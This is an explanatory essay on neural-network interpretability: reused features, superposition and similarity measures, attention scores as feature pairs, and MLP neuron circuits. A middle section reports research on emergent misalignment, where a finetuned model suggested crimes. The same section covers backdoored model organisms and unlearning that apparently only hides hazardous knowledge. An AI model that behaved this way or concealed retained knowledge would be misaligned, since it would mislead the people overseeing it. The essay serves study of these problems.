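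Parde and colleagues could not interpret the 512 numbers of a face embedding one at a time. The middle layers of a face network are a more promising place to look for interpretable neurons, because Diniz and Schwartz found single neurons there that predicted whether a person wore glasses or a hat.

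## Are features reused across inputs, tasks and networks?

A neuron that detects glasses is reused on every face with glasses, which is reuse across inputs. Researchers also speak of reuse when one feature is used for several tasks, when a network uses an old feature for a new purpose after further training, and when separately trained networks learn the same features. Evidence for one kind of reuse is weak evidence for the others.

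### What counts as reuse

A feature is reused if later layers use it in more than one setting. Suppose a neuron responds to car wheels and, weakly, to dogs' eyes. If no later neuron involved in recognising dogs has a weight on it, its response to dogs' eyes doesn't help the network recognise dogs. Cammarata now says that nothing uses the combination in the circuit where a car feature spread into dog neurons, so that circuit isn't an example of reuse.

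A neuron can also respond in two settings because of something that accompanies the supposed feature. Photographers often leave empty space in front of a moving subject, so a neuron that responds to dogs and cars facing left might be responding to the empty space on the left. Pasting the dog and the car onto a plain background would show which it is. The 2020 article *Curve Detectors* separately examines whether certain neurons detect curves, rather than something correlated with them, and whether they respond to curves in general. For the first question, the researchers worked backwards from a neuron to an image that activates it, and got a curve. For the second, they tested curves of many radii, colours and textures.

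The most direct test of whether a network reuses a neuron is to delete it. If deleting the neuron harms the recognition of both dogs and cars, and deleting a random neuron does not, both depend on it. If nothing changes, other neurons may carry the same information and would have to be deleted too. How selectively a neuron responds doesn't show how much the network depends on it. When DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons, "cat neurons" were no more important to the network than neurons with no obvious preference.

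### One pose for dogs and cars

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the essay, Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred pose neurons. Each detects one pose, whether the object is a car, a dog or something else.

Sharing pose detectors across objects saves neurons. A network that had to recognise 20 kinds of object in 10 poses would need 200 detectors if each covered one combination, but only 30 if it had 20 for objects and 10 for poses. However, sharing can cause errors when a picture contains two objects. Suppose a later neuron detects "dog facing left" by adding the outputs of "dog" and "facing left", each 0 or 1, with a bias of −1. It correctly outputs 1 for a dog facing left, but it also outputs 1 for a dog facing right beside a car facing left. Image networks like InceptionV1 reduce this problem because most of their neurons respond to only part of the picture,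 so different copies of the same detector often cover the dog and the car.

The pose neurons are evidence about what makes neurons fire. A stronger test of reuse would be to train a network on vans seen only from the front and on dogs and cars seen from every side, then show it a van from the side. If the network has a shared feature for side views and uses it, it should do better on that view than a network with a separate set of poses for each object.

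### Less room, broader features

Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network has a single car neuron that responds to many kinds of car, while a larger one has many neurons that respond to specific cars.

A small calculation shows why a shortage of neurons should favour broad features. Suppose half of all pictures show dogs and the other half show four kinds of car, equally often. Before seeing anything, the uncertainty about which of the five it is comes to 2 bits. A layer with room for only one on/off neuron could use it in different ways:

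| What the neuron detects | Uncertainty removed | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Any car | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Vans only | 0.54 bits | 1.46 bits |

The usual loss for classification penalises remaining uncertainty, so when a layer has few neurons, training favours a general car neuron. With more neurons, the layer can lower the loss further by distinguishing between cars. Reuse across inputs therefore partly results from compression, and a feature that is used for many inputs in one network may be used for few in a larger one.

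A larger network doesn't have to develop a separate neuron for each kind of car. Two more neurons, "taxi or van" and "taxi or jeep", would distinguish a taxi, a van, a jeep and a sports car by which of them fire, and each would still respond to two kinds. But Cammarata's larger networks seem to develop specific neurons rather than shared ones when they have room.

The small networks merge cars with other cars, which supports Cammarata's account. Superposition could also explain a neuron that covers vans and taxis, since the two are seldom the main subjects of the same photograph, but the same is true of a van and a teapot, so superposition doesn't explain why the networks merge similar objects.

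The essay is informal, and this comparison covers one family of image networks. Language models show a related pattern. According to inneratom-ai, they need a smaller share of their neurons for each token as they grow. Narrower features are not necessarily easier for people to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine models with human participants and found that scale by itself did not make the models easier to interpret. Their models differed in more than size, whereas Cammarata changed the size of one design.

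### Can object features recognise faces?

One way to test whether features are reused across tasks is to train a network on one task and measure how well its features work on another. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained to sort pictures into faces and objects using about 12,900 faces and 12,700 objects. Each network sorted more than 97% of new pictures correctly.

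Telling faces from objects could be easy for reasons that have little to do with faces, so the researchers looked for two effects known from human vision. People see faces in things like electrical sockets, an effect called pareidolia, and find upside-down faces unusually hard to recognise.

| Network | Face-like objects called faces | Ordinary objects called faces | Accuracy lost when faces are upside down | Accuracy lost when objects are upside down |
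|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet169 | 20% | 6% | 7.7 points | −3.8 points |
| ResNet101 | 15% | 5% | 7.6 points | −3.1 points |
| VGG16 | 13% | 5% | 5.0 points | −1.9 points |
| VGG13 | 13% | 6% | 5.9 points | 0.0 points |
| VGG11 | 15% | 7% | 8.1 points | −0.8 points |

A negative loss means that accuracy rose. The pareidolia result is the better evidence, because the networks detected face-like arrangements that they had never been trained to label as faces. The upside-down result has a simpler explanation. Because the networks have only two possible answers, they label a picture without recognisable face features as an object, so turning pictures upside down can lower accuracy on faces but hardly on objects.

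The retrained layer is also effectively a probe. It shows that the frozen features contain enough information to separate faces from objects. Features from a network with random weights might also allow this to some degree, so the same retraining on a random network would be a useful comparison. Zhao and colleagues treat the networks as untrained on human faces because ImageNet masks and blurs them, but ImageNet announced that change in March 2021, and the standard weights for older designs such as VGG may come from training on the original pictures. The effects did persist in networks that the researchers trained on Caltech-256 without its animal pictures.

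They also retrained the last layer to name 1,000 people, and they conclude that even identity recognition can emerge from features learned on objects. In the second-to-last layer, 10% to 20% of the units tracked faces and 20% to 30% tracked objects, with some overlap. About 5% of units would pass their statistical test by chance, so the true share of face-tracking units is smaller than 10% to 20%.

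Features that can be reused for a second task may still do it worse than features trained for it. *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how networks represent words, describes a 2022 experiment in which Dobs and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one on faces and one on objects. Each did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate parts for faces and objects. These results can be consistent with the evidence for reuse, because object features are good enough to find faces and, up to a point, to tell them apart, but a network trained on both tasks gains from having some features for each. Even if the later layers have separate parts, the tasks could still share edge and texture detectors in earlier layers.

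The same disagreement exists about human brains. *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?* (2016) used a network model to argue that the two abilities share a representation, probably in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. On this view, the region is useful for both because it magnifies the differences between things that look alike, such as faces.

A shortage of neurons can make features within one part of a network broader, as it does with car neurons, but it may also reduce the overlap between parts. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), the modules of a small artificial network specialised mostly when resources were tight, and only when the features of the input were meaningfully separable. A likely reason is that a module with plenty of neurons can learn everything, including what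 its neighbour has already learned, while a small one has too few neurons for that duplication.

### Old features after further training

Companies usually pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Finetuning could build new features or change when existing ones are active.

A small change to a neuron's input weights or bias can make it add the same output vector on new inputs. Suppose a neuron's output vector makes a refusal more likely when added to the residual stream. The neuron's weighted input is 3 on questions about explosives and 1.5 on questions about cleaning products, and its bias is −2, so after ReLU its activations are 1 and 0. If finetuning raises the bias to −1, the activations become 2 and 0.5. The neuron now makes the model slightly more likely to refuse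 questions about cleaning products, although its output vector has not changed.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes finetuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When researchers asked the finetuned model for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. Using SAEs, the researchers found features for a "misaligned persona" that were more active in the finetuned models. Pushing activations along the direction of one of these features increased the bad behaviour, and pushing them the opposite way reduced it.

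They propose that the model had already learned the persona from text describing bad behaviour, and that finetuning on bad car advice strengthened it. This would explain why the damage spread beyond cars, since strengthening a feature used for many subjects changes the answers on all of them. The steering experiment confirms that the feature affects the output.

Shone and Dunlap looked for the same thing in individual neurons, in the second part of their November 2026 study. They compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the model before finetuning. Their test cases were "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault:

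- Backdoors, where a particular trigger in the input sets off hidden behaviour.
- Emergent misalignment, as in the car-advice example.
- Subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait.

They conclude that finetuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. The comparison also let them build methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights, and neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Some stability is expected, because finetuning starts from the pretrained weights and often changes them only a little. The auditor's success is more informative, since old labels for neurons would have helped little if finetuning had given the neurons new meanings.

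Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is finetuning meant to make a model forget something. They examined publicly available models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. A low score on a test of that knowledge is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the features behind it.

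*Feature Drift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with SAEs. SAEs trained on a base model reconstruct the activations of its finetuned chat version about as well as those of the base model, although the activations differ systematically. The paper explains this by proposing that the features stay relevant but change when they activate. In a study of refusals, some base-model features had drifted to activate on harmful instructions.

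Reconstruction quality is an insensitive test for new features, however. If finetuning created a feature that accounted for 0.5% of the variance, a dictionary without it would explain only half a percentage point less, which is easy to miss among the usual reconstruction errors. The refusal example is better evidence because it tracks particular features.

There is another reason to be unsure how far these findings extend. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that finetuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Model organisms usually come from narrow finetuning, so their changes may be easier to find and explain than those from the broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

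### Do separate networks learn the same features?

Two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same features, but neurons in the same position will not match. *Curve Detectors* reports that curve-detecting neurons appeared in every image network its researchers had explored in detail. Finding similar neurons by eye is slow and works only if each feature has its own neuron.

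Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares whole layers. It runs the same inputs through two networks, computes the similarity between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and then correlates the two lists of similarities. If photographs of Ana produce similar activations in both networks, and photographs of Ben produce different ones, the score is high even if no neuron in one network resembles a neuron in the other. Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors together doesn't change the score. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, also compares these pairwise similarities.

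Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that such scores can mislead if the features are in superposition. Let z be the list of feature values for an input, and let a network store it as y = Az, where each column of A is a feature's direction. The dot product of the activation vectors for inputs i and j is

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀAᵀAzⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, with G = AᵀA.

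The matrix G holds the overlaps between feature directions, so the similarities depend on how the network packs its features as well as on which features it has. If the features are uncorrelated, average zero and vary equally, the RSA and CKA scores of networks a and b both approach

Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²)),

where Tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

Glasses, beards and hats again make an example small enough to check. Here are three networks with two neurons each:

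| Network | Glasses | Beard | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| R | (1, 0) | not stored | (0, 1) |

P and Q store the same three features, but P represents beards in the direction opposite glasses, while Q represents hats in that direction. Their similarity score is 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.60. R has no information about beards, but its score with P is 2/√(5 × 2) = 0.63. R therefore scores as more similar to P than Q does, even though Q stores all of P's features and R lacks one.

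Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with many features. They also calculated the expected score when two networks store the same n features along independent random directions in m dimensions. It is about m/(m + n), so with 10,000 features in 512 dimensions it is about 0.05, even though the networks contain the same features. If only 10 features are active at once, compressed sensing needs on the order of 10 × ln(10,000/10), or about 70, dimensions to recover them, so 512 should be ample. Real networks trained on similar data probably learn related directions, and Liu and colleagues call independent random ones the worst case.

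This changes how to interpret an earlier finding that smaller models score lower in comparisons with other systems. The smaller models may have learned fewer of the shared features or packed the same ones more tightly.

To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues compared recovered features instead of raw activations. They trained two small networks from different random starts to compress and then recover the same known features. The more the networks compressed the features, the less alike their activations became. But the features recovered from one network still predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, until the networks had too few dimensions for the features to be recovered. Comparing features from SAEs trained without access to the true features restored part of the lost similarity.

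In pretrained vision and language models, too, the features found by SAEs matched better between networks than the raw activations did. Superposition would produce this result, but the SAEs themselves might too. SAEs find sparse features even in random networks, so two networks that receive the same input could appear to share features that neither had learned. Making the same comparison between each trained network and a random one would show how much of the match comes from training.

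Two networks may also encode the same information for different reasons. Rubab and colleagues used linear maps to turn face embeddings into good substitutes for CLIP's. But CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, which may mention a beard, whereas a face network might encode a beard only because it helps identify a particular person.

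## How do attention and prediction use features as templates?

A face recognition system compares two embeddings once, at the end, but a transformer compares vectors in every layer. Attention heads compare positions in the input with one another, and MLP neurons compare each position with patterns learned in training. The last step compares the final vector with one stored vector for each possible next token.

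### How an attention score splits into feature pairs

An attention head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. Let x be the residual stream at the position that collects information, and y the residual stream at a position that might supply some. The head's score for the two is

s = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by √d stops scores from growing just because the vectors are long.

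An SAE can write x as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength zᵢ, plus a constant bias vector and an error. It can do the same for y, with strengths z′ⱼ. Let qᵢ be W_Q times the direction of feature i, and kⱼ be W_K times the direction of feature j. Multiplying out the dot product gives

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + terms that involve a bias or an error.

The pair score, (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d, depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions, so it is the same for every input. The input determines how strongly each feature is active. The active query features determine which key features raise the attention score, and the key features represent what is present at each position.

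Suppose a transformer processes a photograph of a face as a grid of patches. At one patch, a feature for the left lens of a pair of glasses is active with strength 1.5. Two other patches each have one feature active with strength 2.

| Patch | Key feature | Pair score with "left lens" | Attention score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right lens | 1 | 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3 | 98.9% |
| B | Bare cheek | −0.5 | 1.5 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1.5 | 1.1% |

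The shares come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here e³ is 20.1 and e^−1.5 is 0.22.

For a given x, the head scores every other position by taking the dot product of the vector at that position with the same vector, W_KᵀW_Q x/√d. This second vector is a template for the other position, and it depends on which features are active in x. The template need not resemble x. In the example, a left lens produces a template for a right lens.

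### What heads match in a language model

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this formula to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continues with "Sally". Two sets of heads do most of the work:

1. At "Sally", a query feature for first names matches a key feature for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the word before. These heads copy information about "Aunt" forward, so the "Sally" position gains a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle.
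2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names, and in particular for names of aunts and uncles. They attend to "Sally" and copy it, which makes "Sally" the likely next word. Researchers call heads that continue a repeated sequence in this way induction heads.

To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads (3% to 10% of all heads) compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the heads rely on the match, because everything else in the model could still read those features. The researchers suspect they needed so many heads because later heads make up for earlier ones. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

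A head can combine several matches. In a version of the text with "Aunt Mary Sue", ending in "Aunt Mary", Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" on the query side matched "token after Mary" on the key side. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. If the first match were worth 2 and the second 1.5, the scores would add up like this:

| Position | Matches | Score | Share of attention |
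|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue", after "Aunt Mary" | Both | 3.5 | 74% |
| A word after another "Mary" | "Token after Mary" | 2 | 16% |
| The name of another aunt | "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 1.5 | 10% |

Bias terms can also affect attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question partly by attending to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. Part of the attention score comes from the query's bias, which is present at every position, so the heads involved tend to attend to correct answers even when there is no question to answer. Features for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" strengthen this tendency. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or C, the model's choice changed.

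Some heads respond to a mismatch. Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and asked whether it is red, "No". Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the color word to "banana" when the two fit together, and another that does so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature on "23" for numbers spaced five apart matched the "5", and there was no clear sign that the model had added the numbers first. In these cases the pair score measures whether the model has learned that two features belong together, which is a much looser relation than similarity.

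### Scores count only relative to one another

Adding 10 to every score would leave the attention unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A position with a high score can still get little attention. If the photograph in the earlier example had another 200 patches, each with a score of 0, the right lens's share of attention would fall from 98.9% to 9%, even though its score would still be 3. The feature pairs behind a score therefore explain only part of why a head attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs at every position, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that kept attention away from other positions.

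Competition for attention can also reverse the effect of a match. A head's output is the sum of the value vectors at all positions, each weighted by its share of attention. The value vectors come from a third linear map of the residual stream. Suppose a head usually raises "English" when "speaks" follows a Canadian city. "Vancouver" has a score of 2 and adds 1 to "English", while "Montreal" has a score of 4 and subtracts 1. If only Vancouver appears, the output is 1. If both appear, Montreal gets 88% of the attention and the output is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76.

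Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, call the first kind of pattern a skip-gram rule and the second an absence rule. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small and used pair scores to write rules for its features. The rule "If … then" almost fully described one feature in the first layer. For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules predicted fairly well whether the feature was active, but features in later layers required more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. The test was easy in one respect, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 passages that activated each feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all.

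They also found signs of absence rules in more than a quarter of first-layer features. Someone who looks only at text that activates the "English" feature would never see the Montreal rule, because Montreal keeps the feature off.

Weak matches are also a problem because they can add up to a large part of the score. If 300 features are active at each of two positions, there are 90,000 pairs. If each pair adds or subtracts about 0.01 at random, the total will typically have a magnitude of around 3, as large as the match between the two lenses. A list of the ten strongest pairs could then look convincing but leave out half of the score.

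A model may not need all these weak connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further with a penalty on the number of connections between positions, while holding the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits that explained a given behavior had as few as a quarter as many heads as before. Much of the attention in ordinary models is therefore probably redundant, but the extra training also changed the models, so the connections that remain are not necessarily the ones the original models relied on.

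### Attention as memory lookup

The associative memories with an exponential energy function arrive at nearly the same formula from another direction. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, describe a network with two groups of neurons, one holding the current state v and the other with one neuron for each stored memory ξ_μ. If the memory neurons compete through softmax and react much faster than the others, one update of the state is

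v_new = Σ_μ ξ_μ · softmax(ξ_μ · v).

Apart from the factor √d, this is the attention formula, with the state as the query and each memory as both a key and a value. Ramsauer and colleagues had derived the same rule in 2020 from a different starting point.

Suppose the memories are (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the damaged state is (1.5, 0.5). The state's dot products with the memories are 4.5 and 1.5, so the softmax weights are 95.3% and 4.7%, and the new state is (2.86, 0.14). A second update gives (2.999, 0.001), almost exactly the first memory. If the state starts at (1, 1), both memories get half the weight and the update gives (1.5, 1.5), a blend that matches neither.

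The correspondence proves that one attention step can do the work of one memory update. It does not prove that transformers use attention in this way, and there are three important differences:

- A Hopfield network returns the pattern it matched, whereas a transformer has a separate matrix for values and can return something else. An induction head can match "token after Mary" and copy "Sue".
- Training fixes the memories of a Hopfield network. A transformer computes its keys and values from the current input, so what the head looks up is the text in front of it.
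- A Hopfield network repeats the update until its energy stops falling. A head acts once and adds its result to the residual stream, along with the results of other heads and of the MLP, and nothing requires the sum to lie near a stored pattern.

Results about how many memories a Hopfield network can store therefore do not carry over automatically. But they give a reason to expect an exponential function to strongly favor the best match, as large exponents did in the digit networks. A head can still spread its attention widely if several scores are close.

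### Finding the pairs that matter

Kamath and colleagues started with SAE features, so any feature the SAE misses or splits is also missing or split in their results. Other methods look for matching directions in the queries and keys themselves.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the head might match on, such as the category of a word. They pair many queries with keys that have the right category and average the products of their entries, which gives one matrix. They do the same with keys from the wrong category and subtract. Suppose the first entry of each query and key is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second entry measures something else:

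| | Right category | Wrong category | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry × first entry | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Second entry × second entry | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mixed products | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the category entry is left. In a real head, the property lies along directions that mix many entries. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds these directions in the difference.

Lee and colleagues tested this on heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, corresponded to a single direction. When they swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay in the space spanned by these five directions, much of the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping five random dimensions had much less effect. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use information other than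 category.

They also studied questions such as which box holds the jam, after a text that places nine objects in nine boxes. The heads matched on the object's place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and on its identity, which took up nine or ten. Exchanging both moved most of the attention, and exchanging either alone moved only some of it. Part of the heads' scores remained unexplained here too. The method can only find properties that somebody thinks to test, and it gave muddled results in a small trained head when the properties needed more dimensions than the head had.

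Another approach needs no list of properties. The product Ω = W_QᵀW_K contains everything the head's weights contribute to its scores, and singular value decomposition splits it into pairs of directions:

Ω = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ.

The score measures the query along uₖ and the key along vₖ, and weights that pair by σₖ. If a head only attended from left lenses to right lenses, u₁ should be the direction for "left lens" and v₁ the direction for "right lens". Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, proved that this holds after training if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. They also added an attention head to the toy model of superposition. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to match, every pair lined up with its own singular vectors, the most important pairs first. The features that mattered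 to the head also became orthogonal to the others.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features. If they do, a few singular vectors should account for why a head prefers one position to the others. Softmax ignores anything the scores have in common, so the researchers took the score of the attended position minus the average score of the rest, which is 3 − (−1.5) = 4.5 in the example with the lenses. For heads that help the small language model Pythia-160M work out who receives something in a sentence, one to four singular vectors usually accounted for the whole difference, and this number fell during training. When they rotated the singular vectors at random and left the σₖ unchanged, the sparse pattern disappeared, so a few large σₖ can't be its cause. The largest contributions often came from pairs of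 singular vectors with small σₖ.

This supports the idea that singular vectors line up with something the head uses, but it doesn't identify the features. Singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, so they can't all match features that overlap. If two pairs have equal singular values, the decomposition can return any mixture of them, just as PCA can't separate components of equal variance.

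Query-key transcoders learn the features of queries and keys from examples. They use one sparse encoder for queries, another for keys, and a learned mask that switches off most pairs of query and key features.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pair scores from SAE features | SAEs for the residual stream | Inherits the SAE's gaps and errors |
| Contrastive covariances | Examples of a property chosen in advance | Finds only what someone looks for |
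| Singular vectors | The head's weights, and some inputs | Directions at right angles, with no labels |
| Query-key transcoders | Extra training for the queries and keys | The mask may drop weak pairs that add up |

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model features, now lists the strongest query and key features for each unit in a sparse replacement for the attention layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Anyone can use these lists to see what a unit matches, although the replacement may differ from the original heads.

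### Neurons that read one pattern and write another

After attention has gathered information at a position, the MLP neurons there respond to it. Each has a vector rᵢ for reading and a separate vector wᵢ for writing, so an MLP layer adds

Σᵢ f(rᵢ · x) wᵢ

to the residual stream, where f is the activation function. The reading vector works like a matched filter, and a stronger match gives a larger push in the direction wᵢ.

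A layer of neurons works much like attention, with the neurons' reading vectors as keys and their writing vectors as values. However, a neuron's key and value are fixed by training, while attention computes its keys and values from the input. Neurons also don't compete for a share of 100%, so every neuron in a layer can be inactive at once. An attention head's weights must add up to 100% even when no position matches well. If its only two positions scored −10 and −12, the head would still give the first one 88% of its attention.

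In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers work as key-value memories, in which each key detects patterns in the preceding text and each value, especially in the later layers, favors the words likely to come next. This explained how a feature could influence a prediction without a search through the vocabulary.

The last step of the model is itself a comparison with stored vectors. Each possible token has an output vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream, after some rescaling. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of Texas is", and one neuron adds 2 to the score of "Austin":

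| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 67% | 2 | 26% |
| Austin | 1 | 24% | 3 | 71% |
| Houston | 0 | 9% | 0 | 4% |

Softmax applies here too, so Dallas becomes less likely even though its score has not changed. Many small increases to a token's score can have as much effect as one large increase. A neuron that adds 0.05 to the score multiplies the token's odds relative to any other token by only 1.05, but a hundred such neurons together multiply them by 148.

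Neurons can also affect the next word indirectly. A neuron in an early or middle layer may produce a signal that later neurons and attention heads use but that never appears as a word in the output. Even a neuron that stands for a word, such as the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe, may respond to text about very different subjects.

### Circuits of neurons

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behavior. Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, starting with subject-verb agreement. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", even when other nouns come between the subject and the verb.

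They estimated how much each neuron affects the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong verb, then kept the neurons with the largest effects as the circuit and replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average. If the gap stays as large as before, the kept neurons are enough to produce it. They also replaced only the neurons in the circuit with their averages. If the gap then vanishes, few important neurons lie outside the circuit.

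On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect result on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits of SAE features were about as small. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because they used the output of the MLP layer, where the writing vectors have already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. The test covers only MLP neurons, so it does not explain how attention carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb's position.

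Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers two-step questions. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which they sorted into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4.

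Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. We would expect this if the neurons hold the result of the first step, the state, and later parts of the model use it to find the capital. Turning down just one neuron, whose description concerns the word "is" before state capitals, made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 such questions, as if it had finished the first step and skipped the second.

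The evidence is stronger for these effects than for the labels. Lindsey and colleagues had already described the same six groups in a different model, using features from a trained replacement network, so the researchers who sorted the neurons knew what to look for. The labels are also loose. The "Dallas" group consists of a neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. None of the 23 neurons is specific to Dallas, which seems to be represented by a combination of partial matches. The diagram omits the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

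### What an SAE feature does downstream

People usually label SAE features by the text that activates them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read the weights instead and ask four things about each feature:

1. Which input tokens match the direction the SAE's encoder reads?
2. Which output tokens does the feature's dictionary direction make more likely?
3. If the feature is active at a position, how does it change that position's query in the next attention layer?
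4. How does it change that position's key?

The last two use the same qᵢ and kⱼ as the decomposition above, so they need no text at all.

In Gemma-2, about a quarter of the features favored a coherent group of output tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "chilled", and the share was highest in the first and last layers. The exact share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features matched particular input tokens, but almost none favored particular output tokens. In the last layer, more than half favored particular output tokens. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens and Llama does not, which probably explains the difference between the models.

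To check these readings, Liu and Deng set single features to zero on the text that activated them most. They compared each with another feature of similar size from the same layer, active at the same position but without a coherent group of tokens. Removing the chosen feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen feature, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison feature.

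They also searched for features with strong roles in attention. Removing a feature identified from the weights as a focused query changed the attention from its position by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For features identified as popular keys, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

In Gemma, features that didn't favor a coherent group of output tokens tended to play a larger part in the next layer's attention than features that did. A feature whose favored tokens look meaningless may therefore still help determine where a later head attends. In Llama's early layers the pattern reversed, and features that matched input tokens could play the larger part.

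Liu and Deng decide which features are focused queries or popular keys by letting every feature in the dictionary compete as a key in a single softmax. This is artificial, because a real sentence contains far fewer positions, each with many active features. In tests on real text, the method picks out features with large effects on attention, but only on passages where the feature is at its strongest. At ordinary strengths, a feature's effect also depends on what else is active and on which other positions are competing.
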